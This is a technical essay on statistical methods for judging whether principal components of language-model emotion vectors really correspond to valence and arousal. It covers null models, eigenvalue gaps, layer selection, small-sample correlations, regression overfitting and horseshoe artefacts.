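The calculations so far need a guess about the shape of the noise, but several methods build the null model from the data instead. The oldest is parallel analysis, proposed by John Horn in 1965. As *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes it, the analyst simulates data in which each variable has the same variance as in the real data but is unrelated to the others. If the first real eigenvalue is above the 95th percentile of the simulated ones, the analyst keeps that component and tests the second in the same way, stopping at the first failure. Horn used the mean instead of the 95th percentile. Comparisons on simulated data have repeatedly found the method accurate, and when it errs it usually keeps too many components.

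A later version replaces the simulation with shuffling. The analyst randomly permutes the entries within each column of the table of vectors, which keeps every value but breaks the links between columns. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that under certain conditions this method reliably selects the large components, because the shuffling destroys the signal and leaves the noise as it was. The paper also shows that the method misses smaller components. A failed test of PC2 would therefore be poor evidence against an arousal axis, since a strong valence axis can raise the threshold that PC2 has to exceed.

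Permutation can also select too many components when the noise level varies across the table. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) describes such a dataset, with one true component, where permutation selected eleven. The paper proposes flipping the sign of each entry at random instead. This scrambles the signal's pattern but keeps every entry's size and position, so noisy regions stay noisy. If the noise entries are independent and symmetric around zero, an analyst who makes 19 flipped copies and accepts PC1 only when it explains more variance than the first component of every copy will accept pure noise at most 5% of the time.

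Column shuffling and sign flipping both assume that noise is independent across coordinates, which may not hold for activations. Noise in a language model can lie along directions that combine many coordinates, and both methods break up these combinations. The null for Usman's seven tones could then fall back toward 19%, and low-dimensional noise would be mistaken for real structure. Shuffling whole vectors would keep the combinations intact but would not provide a test, because PCA gives the same components regardless of row order.

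Shuffling the individual texts before averaging them avoids this problem. For Usman's data, one would shuffle the labels for the eight tones among the 40 conversations on each coding task, then repeat the entire analysis, including the calm baseline, the rescaling and the PCA. A thousand repetitions would show how large PC1 gets when tone makes no difference. Shuffling leaves each activation intact, so the noise keeps its outliers and its few dominant directions. For the 171-emotion studies, one would shuffle the emotion labels among the stories on each topic.

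It is best to compare the variance along PC1 as well as its share of the total variance. Real differences spread evenly over several directions can give PC1 a smaller share than lopsided noise does, even though the variance along PC1 is much larger.

Cross-validated PCA goes further and estimates how much of each component is signal. The analyst splits the texts of every condition into halves A and B and averages each half separately. For condition i the two averages are sᵢ + aᵢ and sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the part they share and aᵢ and bᵢ are independent errors. The analyst finds the first component w from half A alone and then computes

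(1/(n − 1)) × Σᵢ (w · (sᵢ + aᵢ)) (w · (sᵢ + bᵢ)),

after centring each half. Ordinary PCA would use half A in both brackets and so count its errors as variance. Here the errors in B played no part in choosing w and are unrelated to those in A, so for pure noise the sum averages zero, even if the noise has only three or four dimensions. If PC1 in Usman's map is noise, its cross-validated variance should be near zero. If it is real, most of the variance should remain. Hong and colleagues mention two related methods, bi-cross-validation and double cross-validation, for choosing how many components to keep.

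The result depends on how the analyst splits the texts, because anything common to both halves counts as signal. Randomly splitting the 1,200 stories per emotion removes only the errors specific to individual stories. Putting 50 topics in each half also removes the effects of topic, and using stories by a different model for the second half removes the effects of the first model's writing habits. The analyst can split Usman's four tasks into two pairs, but no split can remove the effect of having only one message per tone.

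## Do the axes survive other emotions, layers and texts?

Each emotion is represented by 1,200 stories, so PC2 in Claude and Gemma is very unlikely to be sampling noise, but it can still change with the choice of emotions. When two directions have almost the same variance, changing a few emotions on the list can rotate one into the other. Arousal can then appear on PC2 in one study but not in another, even if both models represent it equally well.

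### Components with nearly equal variance

PCA's first axis is the direction in which the emotions vary most. If they vary much more in one direction than in any other, removing some emotions barely moves that axis. If they vary almost equally in two directions and much less in the rest, the plane containing those two directions is just as clear, but the direction of greatest variation within it is not. PCA still returns a first axis, and adding a few emotions can rotate it by a large angle.

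Meteorologists, who use PCA to find recurring patterns in weather maps, have dealt with this problem for decades. Their usual guide is a rule of thumb that Gerald North and colleagues published in 1982. As Hannachi, Jolliffe and Stephenson (2007), in *Empirical orthogonal functions and related techniques in atmospheric science*, state it, a component with variance λ, estimated from n independent observations, has a sampling error of about

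Δλ ≈ λ√(2/n).

If the gap between a component's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue is no larger than this error, the two estimated components are arbitrary mixtures of the true ones. *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace, 2005) derives Δλ as one standard deviation, so a 95% interval would be about twice as wide as λ ± Δλ, the range that Hannachi and colleagues call a 95% interval.

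Hollowell does not apply the rule to his own results, but his variance shares are all it needs. In Gemma, PC1, PC2 and PC3 account for 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. The gap between PC1 and PC2 is 13.4 percentage points, and the gap between PC2 and PC3 is only 1.8. If the true shares are close to these, the errors in percentage points are:

| Emotions on the list | Error of PC1 | Error of PC2 | Error of PC3 |
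|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 45 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

PC1 can be distinguished from PC2 even with 27 emotions, because their errors add up to 10.9 points, less than the 13.4-point gap between them. PC2 and PC3 are barely distinguishable even with all 171 emotions. The gap between them is larger than either error but smaller than the two combined, and it would take about 400 emotions for the gap to exceed the combined error. With 45 or 27 emotions, PC2's error alone exceeds the gap.

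Quadrelli and colleagues also estimate how far two components rotate into each other. If γ is the smaller variance divided by the larger, the typical angle in radians is

√γ / ((1 − γ)√n).

The formula gives 6 degrees for PC1 and PC2 in Gemma with 171 emotions, and 16 degrees with 27 emotions. For PC2 and PC3, it gives 31 degrees with 171 emotions and 60 degrees with 45 emotions. The formula holds only for small angles, so the 60 degrees means only that 45 emotions hardly determine the direction of PC2 in the plane of PC2 and PC3.

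These estimates are probably optimistic, because they treat all 171 emotions as independent. In Gemma, the vector for "afraid" has a cosine of 0.99 with "scared", 0.98 with "frightened" and 0.93 with "terrified", so the four words give PCA little more information than one would. Meteorologists face the same problem when one month's weather resembles the next. Quadrelli and colleagues had 168 months of data, which they counted as about 150 independent months in the lower atmosphere and 110 in the stratosphere. If the 171 emotions count as fewer than about 114 independent ones, the gap between PC2 and PC3 is smaller than PC2's error. No standard formula gives the number of independent items that a list of words amounts to.

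The rule describes what would happen if someone drew a new list of emotions from the same pool. For a reader who cares only about these 171 words, the choice of words adds no uncertainty about PC2. Both studies used the same list, so PC2 could match human arousal ratings almost equally well in Claude and Gemma and still be unstable across new lists.

Components separated by a small gap can still be meaningful. In *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, Gille advises treating them as a coupled pair instead of interpreting each separately. For emotions, that would mean asking whether arousal lies anywhere in the plane of PC2 and PC3, not only along PC2.

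### Fewer emotions

Hollowell's own checks are consistent with this calculation. When he fits the PCA to the 45 rated emotions alone, without changing their vectors, PC2 no longer corresponds to arousal.

Hollowell then refitted the PCA to random subsets of 27 emotions, the number used in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. That study found valence on a single component (r up to 0.89), but no single component matched arousal better than 0.54. In two-thirds of Hollowell's subsets, arousal was no longer on PC2. The median correlation fell to 0.43, and the middle half of the subsets ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. The number of emotions therefore explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about whether arousal is a leading axis.

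A rough calculation suggests that rotation alone could explain a drop to 0.43. With the full list, the best combination of PC2 and PC3 correlates with arousal at 0.75, against 0.67 for PC2 alone. Suppose refitting kept the plane of PC2 and PC3 intact but turned PC2 to a random angle within it. PC2's correlation with arousal, ignoring sign, would then be 0.75 times the cosine of its angle from that best combination, with a median of 0.53 and a middle half from 0.29 to 0.69. If PC2 pointed in a random direction among three components instead of two, the median would be 0.38 and the middle half 0.19 to 0.56. Hollowell's figures lie between these two cases. At 27 emotions, then, arousal is about as likely to be found on PC2 as on one or two of its neighbours, and the figures give no evidence that the vectors have lost it.

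The choice of human norms matters less. PC2 from the full list correlates with arousal at 0.64 in the NRC-VAD norms, which cover 161 of the 171 emotions, and at 0.50 in a third set of norms. With 161 emotions, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.08, so 0.64 is eight standard deviations from zero, and arousal is connected to the leading components of this list in Gemma.

Hollowell is right not to count arousal as replicated if the claim is that PC2 *is* arousal. But this test is too strict for judging whether arousal is prominent in the model, because any direction that explains as much variance as another would also move between components when the list of emotions changes.

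### Other layers

Hollowell also repeated the analysis at all 46 layers. The table gives averages over groups of layers. The second column compares each layer's cosines among all 171 emotions with those at layer 31, and the last column ignores signs in the layers before 27.

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Variance share of PC1 | PC1 and valence (r) | PC2 and arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
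| 0–11 | 0.887 | 29% | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 35% | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 29% | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 27% | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 27% | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 32% | 0.648 | 0.646 |

PC1 matches valence at every depth, though only moderately in the first half of the model. It explains the most variance (43%) in layer 10, where it still matches valence weakly, and the least in the layers where the match is strongest.

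Arousal's correlation with PC2, by contrast, changes sign between layers. Using the same sign convention for every layer, Hollowell found correlations of −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. The correlation stays positive only from layer 27 onward. Before that, arousal matches PC1 or PC3 better than PC2.

The model already represents arousal at layer 26, before the jump on PC2 around layer 27. At layer 26, PC2 alone reaches only 0.41 in absolute value, but the best combination of PC2 and PC3 reaches 0.71, nearly as high as the 0.75 at layer 31. At least between layers 26 and 31, most of the jump on PC2 comes from the axes rotating within a plane that already contained arousal. Equivalent figures for the earliest layers would show whether arousal was there from the start.

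### Choosing the best layer

The main results for Claude and Gemma 2 come from a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Van der Ben and colleagues measured every layer of Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using each model's own stories and the other model's, and highlighted the best layers. Their best correlations between PC1 and valence range from 0.72 to 0.83, which they compare with the 0.81 in Claude.

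The highest result across 31 or 40 layers is not comparable with a result from one layer fixed by its depth. The complete tables allow a fairer comparison at two-thirds depth, which is layer 21 in Apertus and layer 28 in Gemma.

| Model and stories | Valence, best layer | Valence, two-thirds depth | Arousal, best layer | Arousal, two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Apertus stories | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.69 | 0.21 (layer 1) | 0.09 |
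| Apertus, Gemma stories | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.57 | 0.45 (layer 26) | 0.22 |
| Gemma, Apertus stories | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.02 | 0.20 (layer 40) | 0.16 |
| Gemma, Gemma stories | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.10 | 0.43 (layer 36) | 0.25 |

At the depth used in the Claude study, PC1 still tracks valence fairly well in Apertus but hardly at all in Gemma-4-E4B. Gemma-4-E4B thus has the weakest result at a layer chosen in advance, although its peak across layers is the highest.

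Chance alone cannot explain the valence peaks of 0.72 to 0.83. If about 160 emotions have ratings and all the layers were independent, the highest of 40 chance correlations would typically be about 0.19. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the typical highest would be lower still. The arousal peaks of 0.43 and 0.45 are also far above this level, but those of 0.20 and 0.21 are not. One of these weaker peaks, for Apertus on its own stories, comes from the first layer measured, and without that layer it falls to 0.17.

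Choosing the layer where each axis peaks separately can also suggest a valence-arousal plane that no single layer has. In Gemma on its own stories, PC2 correlates with arousal at only 0.17 at the layer where valence peaks, and PC1 correlates with valence at only 0.12 at the layer where arousal peaks. Both axes are reasonably clear at layer 4, with correlations of 0.67 for valence and 0.41 for arousal. Apertus on Gemma stories does better, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.45, both at layer 26.

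In Gemma-4-E4B, on the model's own stories, the correlation between PC1 and valence falls from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. Yet the overall arrangement of emotions stays similar, scoring 0.73 or above on a scale from 0 to 1 for any pair of layers. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that valence information survives the drop. One would expect this pattern if another direction began to explain more variance than valence, moving valence to PC2 or PC3. Correlating the later components with valence would test this, but the published tables cover only PC1.

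The valence direction also changes between layers. In Apertus on its own stories, the absolute cosine between any two layers' valence directions is at most 0.49, even in the last third of the model, where the arrangement of emotions hardly changes. Two layers can therefore have similar arrangements of emotions but different valence directions, so a valence vector taken from one layer may not measure valence in another.

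### Other stories

The arousal peaks depend heavily on which model wrote the stories, exceeding 0.4 only on Gemma's, while the valence peaks change little. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma describes more bodily signs of excitement, but they have not checked this. The difference can't be explained by models reading their own writing, because Apertus does better on Gemma's stories than on its own.

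The small number of stories may exaggerate the difference. Near the detection threshold, a slightly weaker signal can make a roughly correct component useless, and with nine stories per emotion, arousal may be close to that threshold. Topics also add noise. Each corpus covers 100 topics but has only nine stories per emotion, so different emotions must often have different topics, whose effects then don't cancel as they do in the Claude study. More Apertus stories would help show which explanation is right. If Apertus stories contain less arousal, the correlation should stay low even with more stories, unless a weak signal eventually clears the threshold. Rating the stories for arousal would show directly whether they contain less of it.

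Hollowell's 0.67 is based on more than a hundred times as many stories, written by yet another writer, Claude, so it does not show which of these differences matters.

### Stories, faces and scenes

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* varies the material much more widely, but with only six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Three models that accept both text and images processed seven sources, and the researchers extracted six vectors from each combination. These are the mean correlations over the three models, ignoring sign:

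| Source | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by Gemini | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Photographs of faces (AffectNet) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Photographs of faces (RAF-DB) | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Generated portraits | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Generated scenes | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Arousal is strong in some text sources and weak in others, and the same is true of images, so whether a source is text or images doesn't explain the variation. With only six emotions, any single arousal figure in the table is weak evidence.

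The source also changes the relations among the emotions more than the model does. Rankings of the 15 distances between pairs of emotions have a median correlation of 0.95 when two models process the same source, but 0.66 when one model processes two different sources. A second measure, which compares the overall arrangement of the emotions, gives 0.99 and 0.90. As in Jeong's study, the models' results are similar partly because the material is identical. Two of the three models also have related language components, although the results of the third, Ministral-3, match theirs just as well.

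Much of the difference between sources comes from RAF-DB. Its ranking of the distances between emotions has a median correlation of 0.04 with the rankings from the other six sources, compared with 0.75 among those six. In all three models, RAF-DB puts disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger. It also has the highest arousal correlation in the table, so a high correlation on PC2 doesn't guarantee that the distances between emotions are typical.

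The AffectNet photographs show the effect of the eigenvalue gap clearly. The researchers recomputed the axes on five random subsets of 377 photographs per emotion, out of 3,000.

| Model | Variance shares of PC1 and PC2 | PC1 and valence over five subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 34.0% and 29.8% | 0.81 ± 0.22 |
| InternVL3.5 | 37.0% and 29.2% | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| Ministral-3 | 39.5% and 27.4% | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

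The valence correlation varies more between subsets when the gap is smaller. Three models are too few to prove this pattern, though the theory predicts it. With these six emotions, even valence is unstable because another axis is nearly as strong.

On the same photographs, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 share a PC2 that is not arousal. Their PC2 scores correlate at −0.92, and because the sign of a component is arbitrary, this means the two models order the emotions almost identically. Yet the scores correlate with human arousal at only 0.23 and 0.03. Agreement between models shows that a component is reproducible on that material, but calling it arousal requires separate evidence.

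The arousal correlations also depend on which texts are used. The researchers recomputed the vectors using only the stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL had recognised correctly. For the stories by Qwen3-Max, arousal correlations rose from 0.25–0.30 to 0.77–0.83. For those by Qwen3-VL, they fell from about 0.8 to 0.59–0.66. Discarding unclear stories can therefore determine whether a study reports an arousal axis. The filtered sets were much smaller (188 and 82 stories per emotion instead of 1,200), so part of the change may come from sample size.

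### Predicting an emotion that was left out

Correlations with two human scales test only the leading components. To test whether the relations among all six emotions are the same in two sets of vectors, such as one from stories and one from photographs, the researchers rotated the first set to fit the second using only five emotions. They then applied the same rotation to the sixth emotion's vector and measured its cosine with the vector for that emotion in the second set.

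The test has to leave one emotion out because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can make almost any two small sets look alike. When the researchers fitted the rotation to all six emotions, even random vectors reached an average cosine of 0.86. When they left the sixth emotion out of the fit, random vectors scored about zero.

Real vectors did better. The cosine for the left-out emotion was 0.59 to 0.73 between two sets of stories, 0.29 to 0.53 between stories and every image source except RAF-DB, and 0.08 to 0.21 between stories and RAF-DB. It averaged 0.31 between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, whose vectors have cosines near zero before rotation. The left-out emotion isn't completely new to the procedure, because the researchers had subtracted the mean of all six emotions from every vector. They allowed for this by shuffling the emotion labels 500 times and repeating the whole test. All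 27 comparisons between stories and image sources other than RAF-DB were more than two standard deviations above the shuffled results, as were four of the nine with RAF-DB.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* gives good evidence that part of the arrangement of emotions carries over between models and between text and images. The test doesn't involve naming any axis, so it would succeed equally well if the emotions were organised by something other than valence and arousal.

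## How much do labels and curve fitting contribute?

Most studies match a component to valence or arousal by correlating it with human ratings. Others build the axis from ratings, and some also report that the emotions form a circle. Each step can make ordinary vectors look more orderly than they are, especially when there are few emotions.

### Correlations from a handful of emotions

By convention, a correlation is significant if a random ordering would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. The threshold is 0.81 for six emotions, 0.75 for seven, 0.38 for 27 and 0.29 for 45. Passing it only means that the true correlation is probably not zero. To estimate how strong the correlation is, statisticians usually follow Ronald Fisher and convert r to

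z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the two results back. For r = 0.90 and n = 6, z is 1.47 and its standard error 0.58, so z lies between 0.34 and 2.60, and r between 0.33 and 0.99.

| Emotions | Comparison | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | PC1 and valence, vision-language models (median) | 0.90 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
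| 6 | PC2 and arousal, vision-language models (median) | 0.58 | −0.44 to 0.95 |
| 27 | PC1 and valence, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| 45 | PC1 and valence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| 45 | PC2 and arousal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.45 to 0.80 |

The highest correlation in the table is therefore among the least informative. With only six emotions, an r of 0.90 is compatible with an axis that accounts for anywhere from 11% to 98% of the variation in rated valence. Having 21 datasets hardly narrows that range, because they all use the same six emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* is the source of the two medians, and its individual valence correlations run from 0.47 to 0.98.

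Fisher's interval also assumes that the emotions are a random sample, which these six are not. Happiness is the only clearly pleasant one, so an axis that separated it from the other five and ordered those at random would still match valence fairly well. Larger lists can have a milder form of this problem. Hollowell points out that in the published plot for Claude, the most pleasant emotions form a detached cluster at one end of PC1, while in Gemma they blend gradually into the rest. Such a cluster raises a linear correlation, which may explain part of the difference between Claude's 0.81 and Gemma's 0.72. He is judging by eye from a published figure, so this is only a suggestion.

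### More chances to match

The 5% threshold is correct only if the researcher compares one component with one scale. Six emotions have five components, and their squared correlations with any set of ratings add up to exactly 1, so at least one component must correlate at 1/√5 = 0.45 or more, even if the ratings are random numbers. Two components can't both exceed the 0.81 needed for significance, because 0.81² is more than half, so the chances of a match add up. A researcher who accepts a match with either of two components has a 10% chance of finding a significant one, and one who searches all five has a 25% chance. If the researcher searches all five for a match with either valence or arousal, and the two scales are unrelated, the chance rises to 1 − 0.75² = 44%. Including dominance as a third unrelated scale raises it to 58%.

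The study of vision-language models avoids most of this because it always compares PC1 with valence and PC2 with arousal. It does choose the sign of each component to agree with the Russell and Mehrabian ratings. Some such choice is unavoidable, but it raises the median correlation for random orderings of six emotions from zero to 0.35. The reported median of 0.58 for arousal should therefore be compared with 0.35, and a random ordering with its sign chosen the same way reaches 0.58 about 23% of the time. The study also uses a second set of ratings, NRC-VAD, which gives a median of 0.66 for arousal. Picking the better of the two figures gives the axis another chance to match.

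The plots in the same study make the match with human ratings look closer than the correlations indicate, because the researchers rotate each map of the six emotions, and mirror it if necessary, to fit the ratings as closely as possible. This fitting raises the average variance shared by two unrelated maps of six random points from about 10% to about 28%. The researchers disclose the rotation and don't use it for the correlations.

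None of this undermines the results from 171 emotions. If Hollowell had searched all 170 components in all 46 layers and tried three sets of ratings, for a total of 23,460 comparisons, the probability of finding a match as strong as Gemma's 0.67 for arousal by chance would still be only about 1%. In fact, he fixed the layer and the signs in advance.

### Axes fitted to ratings

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* instead builds its axes from ratings. The researchers used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that human annotators labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. They kept comments with exactly one label, recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activation at each comment's last token, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They then asked the model itself to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to +1, and averaged its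 answers to three versions of the question.

The next step is a PCA of the 27 vectors. Let Z be the table of their scores on the first k components and y the centred ratings for valence. The researchers look for the weights β that minimise

‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖².

The first term is the error in reproducing the ratings. The second is a penalty on large weights, which makes this a ridge regression, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weighted combination of components becomes the valence axis. The researchers fit an arousal axis in the same way, then adjust the two axes to be at right angles.

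Positions along the fitted axes correlate with the ratings at up to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. In two other models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.97 for valence and 0.79 and 0.81 for arousal. All of these correlations are in-sample, because the same 27 ratings are used to fit the axes and to test them. They are not comparable with the 0.81 and 0.66 in Claude, because the Claude study didn't use ratings to find its components.

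How high would they be if the ratings had nothing to do with the vectors? Centred ratings of n emotions can vary in n − 1 dimensions, and the scores on k components span k of them. Without a penalty, regression reproduces whatever part of the ratings lies in those k dimensions. For random ratings, the expected share of the variation is therefore

R² = k/(n − 1).

With 27 emotions and all 26 components, R² is 1, so the regression would reproduce any ratings perfectly, including a list of telephone numbers.

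| Components used (k) | Typical chance correlation | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The paper gives neither k nor λ, so we can't tell which row applies. Llama's arousal correlation of 0.87 is significant if the researchers used 14 components or fewer, but at 20 components random ratings would typically produce the same value. The arousal correlations for the two Qwen models are significant only up to 10 and 11 components. The penalty strengthens the researchers' evidence because it reduces how well a regression can fit random ratings, but selecting the best of Llama's 32 layers weakens it because each layer is another chance for a good fit.

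The valence result doesn't depend on labels or curve fitting. PC1 alone correlates with the valence ratings at 0.89 in Llama, and for 27 emotions the standard deviation of a chance correlation is only 0.20. For arousal, the best single component reaches 0.54. Searching ten components in one layer would produce a match that strong by chance about 4% of the time, and searching more layers would make one more likely. The evidence for arousal in this study therefore comes mostly from the regression.

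### Two emotions that define arousal

Another weakness of the arousal ratings is that they cover few low-arousal words. GoEmotions has no label such as calm, serene or bored. In the paper's published list of 27 words, Llama rates only sadness (−0.60) and disappointment (−0.47) below zero for arousal. It rates relief at exactly 0 and the other 24 words above zero. Sadness and disappointment account for 58% of the total variation in the arousal ratings.

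An axis that put sadness and disappointment at one end and treated the other 25 emotions as identical would correlate with the ratings at 0.79, not much below Llama's 0.87. The regression may have found a direction for arousal in general, but a direction for what sadness and disappointment have in common, perhaps loss or resignation, could produce most of that correlation.

Llama also gives some odd ratings, with grief mildly activated (0.20) and sadness the calmest emotion of all. The researchers partly address this by repeating the fit with human ratings from NRC-VAD. The correlation for arousal rises from 0.87 to 0.95 in Llama, from 0.79 to 0.83 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.81 to 0.87 in Qwen3-14B. The valence directions from the two fits have a cosine above 0.9 in every layer of all three models. So the axes aren't a product of the model's odd ratings. But the new correlations are also in-sample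 and use the same 27 vectors, so they don't show that the arousal axis would correctly place an emotion outside that set.

One could test this by leaving out one emotion at a time, repeating the PCA and the regression on the other 26, and predicting the missing emotion's rating. If the arousal axis reflected only what distinguishes sadness and disappointment from the other emotions, its predictions would be poor for those others and worst for whichever of the two was left out.

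### From 27 emotions to 44,728 words

As their main check on new material, the researchers ran 44,728 single English words from NRC-VAD through Llama, projected each activation onto the two axes, and compared the results with human ratings. The best correlations were 0.71 for valence, at layer 6, and 0.23 for arousal, at layer 7. With so many words, a correlation of 0.23 is far beyond chance, but the arousal axis accounts for only about 5% of the variation in arousal ratings, while the valence axis accounts for about 50% of the variation in valence ratings.

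Overfitting, in which the regression fits chance features of the 27 emotions, may not explain the whole drop from 0.87 to 0.23, because the test also changes the material. Each emotion vector is an average over many comments, which removes most of the random variation, while each word contributes a single activation. The comments are whole passages by people expressing something, and the words include thousands that have little to do with emotion. The researchers also argue that arousal depends on context that an isolated word can't supply, and they cite earlier work that found the same difference between the two scales.

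PC1 correlates with valence at 0.89 without having been fitted to it, so overfitting can't explain why even the fitted axis reaches only 0.71 on words. The change in material matters because something about single words makes the task harder.

When the researchers asked the three models to rate the same 44,728 words directly, the answers correlated with human ratings at 0.80 to 0.86 for valence but only 0.44 to 0.55 for arousal. A model whose direct arousal ratings match people's poorly is unlikely to have an internal axis that matches them much better. For valence, the axis's correlation with human ratings is about 85% of that of the models' direct answers. The same percentage for arousal would give a correlation of about 0.42, but the actual figure is 0.23, roughly half of that. A good part of the drop from valence to arousal therefore probably comes from the difficulty of rating single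 words for arousal. Overfitting, or the influence of sadness and disappointment, would have to explain the rest.

Fitting a new arousal axis to half of the words and testing it on the other half would distinguish between these explanations. If the new axis also reached only about 0.23, single words would be the problem. If it reached 0.5, Llama's activations would contain much more information about arousal than the axis from the 27 emotions captures.

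### What a circularity score measures

When the researchers plot the 27 emotion vectors on the fitted axes, the points look roughly like a circle, which the researchers compare to Russell's circumplex. They measure how circular the arrangement is by fitting a circle to the points and dividing the mean distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would have an infinite score, because all the distances would be equal.

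To interpret a score, we need to know what data with no ring would get. Points drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, which are densest in the middle, score √(π/2)/√(2 − π/2), or about 1.9. Fitting the centre to the points raises this slightly. An evenly filled disc, which has no hole in the middle, scores 2.8.

| Arrangement | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Normal cloud | 1.9 |
| Evenly filled disc | 2.8 |
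| Qwen3-14B, layer 24 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 5 | 4.1 |
| Llama's own ratings of the 27 words | 5.7 |

The points for Qwen3-14B are no more ring-shaped than a filled disc, and those for Qwen3-8B are only slightly more so. Llama's score at layer 5 is clearly higher, but scores vary a good deal between layers, and the researchers plot a different layer.

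The last row, calculated from the published ratings, shows that a high score doesn't require a circle. Llama's ratings form two columns, with 13 pleasant emotions on the right and 14 unpleasant on the left. A third of the fitted circle is empty, between sadness at the lower left and relief at the right. The ratings still score 5.7 because the two columns are at similar distances from a point between them, and the score measures only how much those distances vary, not where the points are around the circle.

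The ratings also matter because the regression was designed to reproduce them. With enough components, it would arrange even 27 random vectors in the same pattern as the ratings, apart from stretching one axis relative to the other. The researchers acknowledge that some circular organisation is therefore expected, and they base their case for real structure on the word ratings and on steering experiments, in which they add the axes to the model's activations. A simple control would shuffle the ratings among the emotions, keeping each pair of valence and arousal together, and repeat the fit many times. If the shuffled versions also scored around 4, the circle would have come from the ratings.

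Hollowell's map of Gemma has the advantage that he built it without using ratings. He calls it a circumplex because the emotions he labelled appear in the expected quadrants, with outraged at the upper left, playful at the upper right, compassionate at the lower right and depressed at the lower left. This is good evidence for two separate dimensions, but it doesn't show that the emotions form a circle, because a square or a filled disc would also have points in all four quadrants. Circular order is a stronger claim, and psychologists have developed specific tests for it.

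### Arches and waves

PCA can also create curved patterns on its own. Ecologists, archaeologists and psychologists have all seen items that lie along a single line appear on an arch in their maps. This arch is known as a horseshoe or, in psychology, the Guttman effect. For emotions, such an arch could look very much like a second dimension.

*Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) explains how this happens, using the records of 401 members of the US House of Representatives across 669 votes in 2005. The paper defines the distance d between two members as the share of votes on which they disagreed. It then replaces d with 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which hardly changes small distances but compresses large ones, and draws a map. The members form two horseshoes, one for each party.

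Their explanation needs only one dimension. It assumes that members are evenly spaced along a line from left to right, and that each bill divides them at a random point. Two members then disagree on a share of bills equal to the distance between them. With exact distances, the map would be a straight line. If large distances are compressed, members at opposite ends look too close together for a straight line, so the map has to bend.

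The components then resemble waves. If t is a member's position on the line, from 0 to 1, the scores are roughly

PC1 = cos(πt) and PC2 = cos(2πt) = 2·PC1² − 1.

PC1 measures position along the line. PC2 is high at both ends and low in the middle, and you can calculate an item's PC2 score from its PC1 score. PC2 therefore adds no information about the items, although PCA produces it as a separate component at right angles to PC1.

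PCA produces waves whenever similarity depends smoothly on how far apart items are. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives them for physical systems on a regular grid where every location is equivalent. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes the same effect in genetics. Nearby populations tend to be genetically similar, and this alone produces periodic shapes on maps of the components, which can be mistaken for traces of migration. John Novembre and Matthew Stephens had warned of this in 2008. In neuroscience, where recordings change smoothly over time, Maxwell Shinn called the resulting patterns phantom oscillations in 2023. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, warns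 that intuitive patterns can mislead because methods such as PCA optimise a statistical property of the data, not the plausibility of the explanation.

A list of emotions has no order in time or space, so the versions from genetics and neuroscience don't apply directly. They would if someone ran a PCA over successive layers or tokens, but the emotion studies average over tokens, or use only the last one, and analyse each layer separately. The version from the House votes is a more serious possibility, because valence could be the hidden line. Suppose a model ordered emotions only by valence, from misery through neutrality to bliss, and represented any two very different emotions as about equally far apart. PC1 would be valence, and PC2 would separate strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, from neutral ones. Since strong feelings tend to be high in arousal, a researcher would probably call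 PC2 arousal and find that it matched human ratings.

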